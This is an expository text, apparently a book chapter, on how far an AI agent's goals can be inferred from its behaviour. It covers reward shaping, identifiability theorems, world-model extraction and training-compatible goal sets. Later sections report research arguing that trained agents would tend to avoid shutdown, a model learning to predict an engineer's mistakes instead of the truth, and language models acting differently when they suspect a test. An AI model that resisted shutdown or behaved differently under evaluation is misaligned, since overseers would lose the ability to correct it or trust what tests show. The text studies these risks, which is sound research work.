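Imagine an agent in a world of two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or move, and it always goes to B and stays there. One explanation is that it gets a reward *R* of 1 for every step that ends in B. Suppose also that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9.

We can construct other explanations by giving each room *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential. The reward for a step from *s* to *s*′ then becomes

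*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The table shows the original reward and two altered versions. Room A has a potential of 0 in both.

| Step | Original reward | With Φ(B) = 10 | With Φ(B) = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | −20 |

Going to B and staying there is the best plan under all three rewards, but what the agent likes and dislikes is very different under each. Under the first, it likes every step it spends in B. Under the second, it likes arriving and hates leaving. Under the third, it dislikes every step in B and stays only because leaving would be worse.

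The alteration, known as potential shaping, never changes which plan is best. Along any path, the potential added on entering a room cancels the potential subtracted on the next step, after discounting. Only the potential of the starting room remains, so every plan from that room gains or loses the same amount.

Shaping matters little if the observer only wants to predict behaviour. Rewards that differ only by shaping make the same actions optimal in any environment with the same discount, so an observer who picked the wrong one would still predict what the agent does, despite misdescribing what it likes.

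Other ambiguities are more serious. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what several kinds of behaviour leave undetermined. A perfect agent reveals less than one that makes random mistakes, as long as the second agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The perfect agent shows only which action is best, while the frequency of the other agent's mistakes also shows how much better that action is than the alternatives.

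But even the agent that makes mistakes does not reveal how its reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose that pulling a lever leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 10 for red and −8 for blue, so both explain the same behaviour. If someone rewires the lever so that it always leads to the blue room, an agent with the first reward should keep pulling it and an agent with the second should stop.

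Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an action has different effects in a new environment, a reward inferred in the old one can be arbitrarily wrong about that action. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, which is natural if goals are outcomes. Watching the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

One of Ng and Russell's methods was to choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the rule is a convention and adds no evidence about the agent.

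### Rational, perverse or without a reward

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, for example by always choosing the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. At least three such pairs fit the agent that goes to room B:

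- It wants to be in B and always chooses the best action.
- It wants to avoid B and always chooses the worst action.
- It has no reward, and its planner produces "go to B and stay" regardless.

The last description fits a purely selected system, such as the Connect Four network that does not look ahead. Training made its winning moves more likely, but the network does not use a reward to choose a move.

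For any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to favour the rational agent over the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the two agents are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

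An explanation that gives the agent no reward is even simpler. Any planner and reward that explain a policy can be run to produce that policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Specifying the policy with no reward adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so no other explanation can be more than a few lines shorter. The argument assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short, which is a mild requirement.

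An explanation that people would find reasonable needs more information than the empty ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of their preferences would need the size of this effect for each person and product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the reasonable explanation more complex, but they offer this as a conjecture.

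The three descriptions make the same predictions, so choosing between them matters mainly to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, or to change it. For example, KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but this is evidence that it was trying to win only if we assume that search helps a player get what it wants. A program that wanted to lose, but got worse at losing the more it searched, would produce the same games. We can dismiss that possibility because KataGo's code makes its search favour moves that the network rates as likely to win.

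Researchers usually respond by assuming more about the planner. Skalse and Abate review methods that allow for known human tendencies, such as risk aversion and a steep preference for immediate rewards. In one empirical study they describe, assuming the wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, and assuming a more accurate one reduced them. Another project tried to learn the planner from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

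People do judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and suggest building a minimal set of these assumptions into the inference. Researchers can also look inside a neural network, as they did when they read and edited the Sokoban network's plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) searches language models' internal representations for information about goals, without assuming a particular reward.

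### An optimal agent that is still unpredictable

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the observer a much easier task. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. Even then, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

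Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI cannot tell them apart. In training, two of the types have normal blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The table shows which treatments work under two possible world models.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
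|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | Not normal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Not normal | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Not normal | Neither | B | A |

Both models fit the results in training, where A worked for 40% of patients and B for 60%. With the second drug, model 1 predicts success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, while model 2 predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI that had learned model 1 would therefore choose B and one that had learned model 2 would choose A, but nothing in the AI's past behaviour shows which model it has.

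The models disagree only about patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, because training never showed how those patients would respond. To rule out A, the observer therefore has to show that B would be better even if B failed for all of these patients and A worked for all of them. Let *q* be the share of patients who already had normal blood pressure, and let *a* and *b* be the success rates of A and B among them. The observer can rule out A if

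*qb* > *qa* + (1 − *q*)

In the example, *q* = 0.4, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so A remains possible. With the same success rates, the observer could rule A out only if more than two-thirds of patients already had normal blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is exact. If the condition fails, some world model fits all the observations and still makes A the better choice.

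The observer cannot rule anything out if they learn that the causes of blood pressure will change but not how they will change. The same is true if the AI has learned a substitute for its intended goal and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

These limits describe the worst case, since they count every world model that fits the data, however odd. Observing the AI in other environments narrows the possibilities, and so does a justified assumption about causes. Suppose we know that the AI expects patients who take the drug to respond like patients whose blood pressure was already normal. It would then expect A to work for half of them and B for all of them, so it would choose B. But we would need evidence for that assumption beyond the AI's training behaviour, such as how it learns or what researchers find inside it.

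### What a competent agent must know

A result from the same research group at Google DeepMind seems to suggest the opposite. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices.

The observer offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a push opens a door with probability 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer asks the agent to push the door ten times and get it to open either at most six times or more than six times. The agent must commit to one of these goals with its first action. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a competent agent bets on more than six. If the observer moves the dividing line to seven, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so the agent bets on at most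 seven instead. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7.

The theorem applies to agents that take goals as instructions, including goals made up of a sequence of up to *n* steps. Suppose that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some effect is *P*, the observer's estimate will be wrong by at most

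√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.01 when *n* is 5,001. For an agent half as successful as a perfect one, *n* must be 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof applies only if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of actions do not change over time. The agent must also see the whole state and choose without randomness. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes these last two conditions, although an agent that randomises must achieve more than half the best possible success rate. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals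 is enough.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the extracted model still became more accurate on average as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that are competent only at goals they must reach on the next step. Such an agent can choose perfectly even if none of the probabilities can be recovered from its policy. Selection can therefore produce optimal behaviour without a world model if the task never requires more than one step.

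For longer tasks, the theorem weakens the contrast between selected and predictive systems. A policy produced entirely by selection must still contain the information needed for prediction if it is competent at enough goals. But the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier companion theorem on causal models leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents its model internally.

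This result is compatible with the medical example because the theorem concerns new goals in a familiar environment, while the medical AI has an old goal in a changed one. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, because an agent can predict the effects of all its actions without knowing which of two things that vary together causes the other. The medical AI had learned how patients with normal blood pressure responded, but this did not establish what would happen if a drug changed the blood pressure of the other patients.

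The theorem also assumes the goal is known. An observer needs two of the goal, the policy and the world model to work out the third, so someone who has only the policy cannot use this method to find the goal.

### What the selection process adds

Information about training can narrow the range of goals that fit an agent's behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the rewards under which the trained agent's action was the best available in every situation it met in training. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level, but not for avoiding coins.

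Working out the set requires knowing which situations training covered. Someone studying the finished agent would have no particular reason to test what happens when the coin moves unless they knew that it had always been at the far right during training.

But the set is still enormous, because goals in it can assign any value to situations that never came up in training. Krakovna and Kramar use this to argue that a trained agent would probably avoid being shut down. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to any of nine states that it could keep returning to. Any goal in the set for which shutting down is best must value the shutdown state more than each of the other nine. Swapping the shutdown state's value with that of one of the others produces a goal for which carrying on is better, because the agent can collect the higher value repeatedly. There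 are nine possible swaps, and none affects anything that happened in training, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least nine favour avoiding it.

To get a probability from this count, the paper assumes that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. That is doubtful for the same reason as the argument that counts the goals of possible schemers, and also because the maze agents' preferences depended predictably on what they had trained on. The proof further assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives future rewards a lot of weight, and that it cannot return to any situation from training. The result shows that a training record rules out little, but it is weak evidence about what a particular agent would do.

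Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, and the training method does not favour one agent over another when they perform equally well, training may produce an agent with either goal. In their example, a model learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels. As long as the engineer is right, a model that reports the truth and one that predicts the engineer's label earn the same reward.

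If the engineer makes predictable mistakes, only a model that predicts the engineer's label can earn the full reward. Knowing about these mistakes would narrow the candidate goals, though in this case it rules out the one the developers wanted. The developers could also use that knowledge to test the model, by giving it code with planted faults that the engineer would probably miss.

The set of goals compatible with training can be too broad, but it can also leave out goals a planner might have, because a wrong goal can survive if training penalises it only rarely. Developers should therefore consider such goals too.

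Developers don't have to guess every wrong goal in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training in which a second program looks for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, but has learned to run to that corner instead. The second program will then move the cheese elsewhere, even though nobody has specified that corners matter. The paper proves that ideal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralisation in every maze the program can generate, provided that the reward is correct there too. The methods available in 2025 were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

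Choosing what to test also takes skill. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour. They scored each reconstruction by how closely its actions matched the original's. The best model removed 72% of the difference between a simple starting program and the original, and the weakest removed 34%. In one snake game, GPT-5 found that the hidden program had gone up where a simple food-chasing rule would have gone left. It examined a position where both moves led closer to food, then suggested that the program avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves in a tie. The preference for vertical moves would be a trace in habit.

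The models could also design opponents to provoke informative behaviour. Across four models and five games, this helped in 16 of 20 cases, but the average benefit was small and went mainly to the two stronger models.

The hidden programs could not recognise an experiment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard results about recovering rewards assume that collecting the data does not change the agent's policy. A language model may break this assumption by behaving differently when it suspects a test. Even a well-chosen test would then show only how the model behaves under that suspicion.
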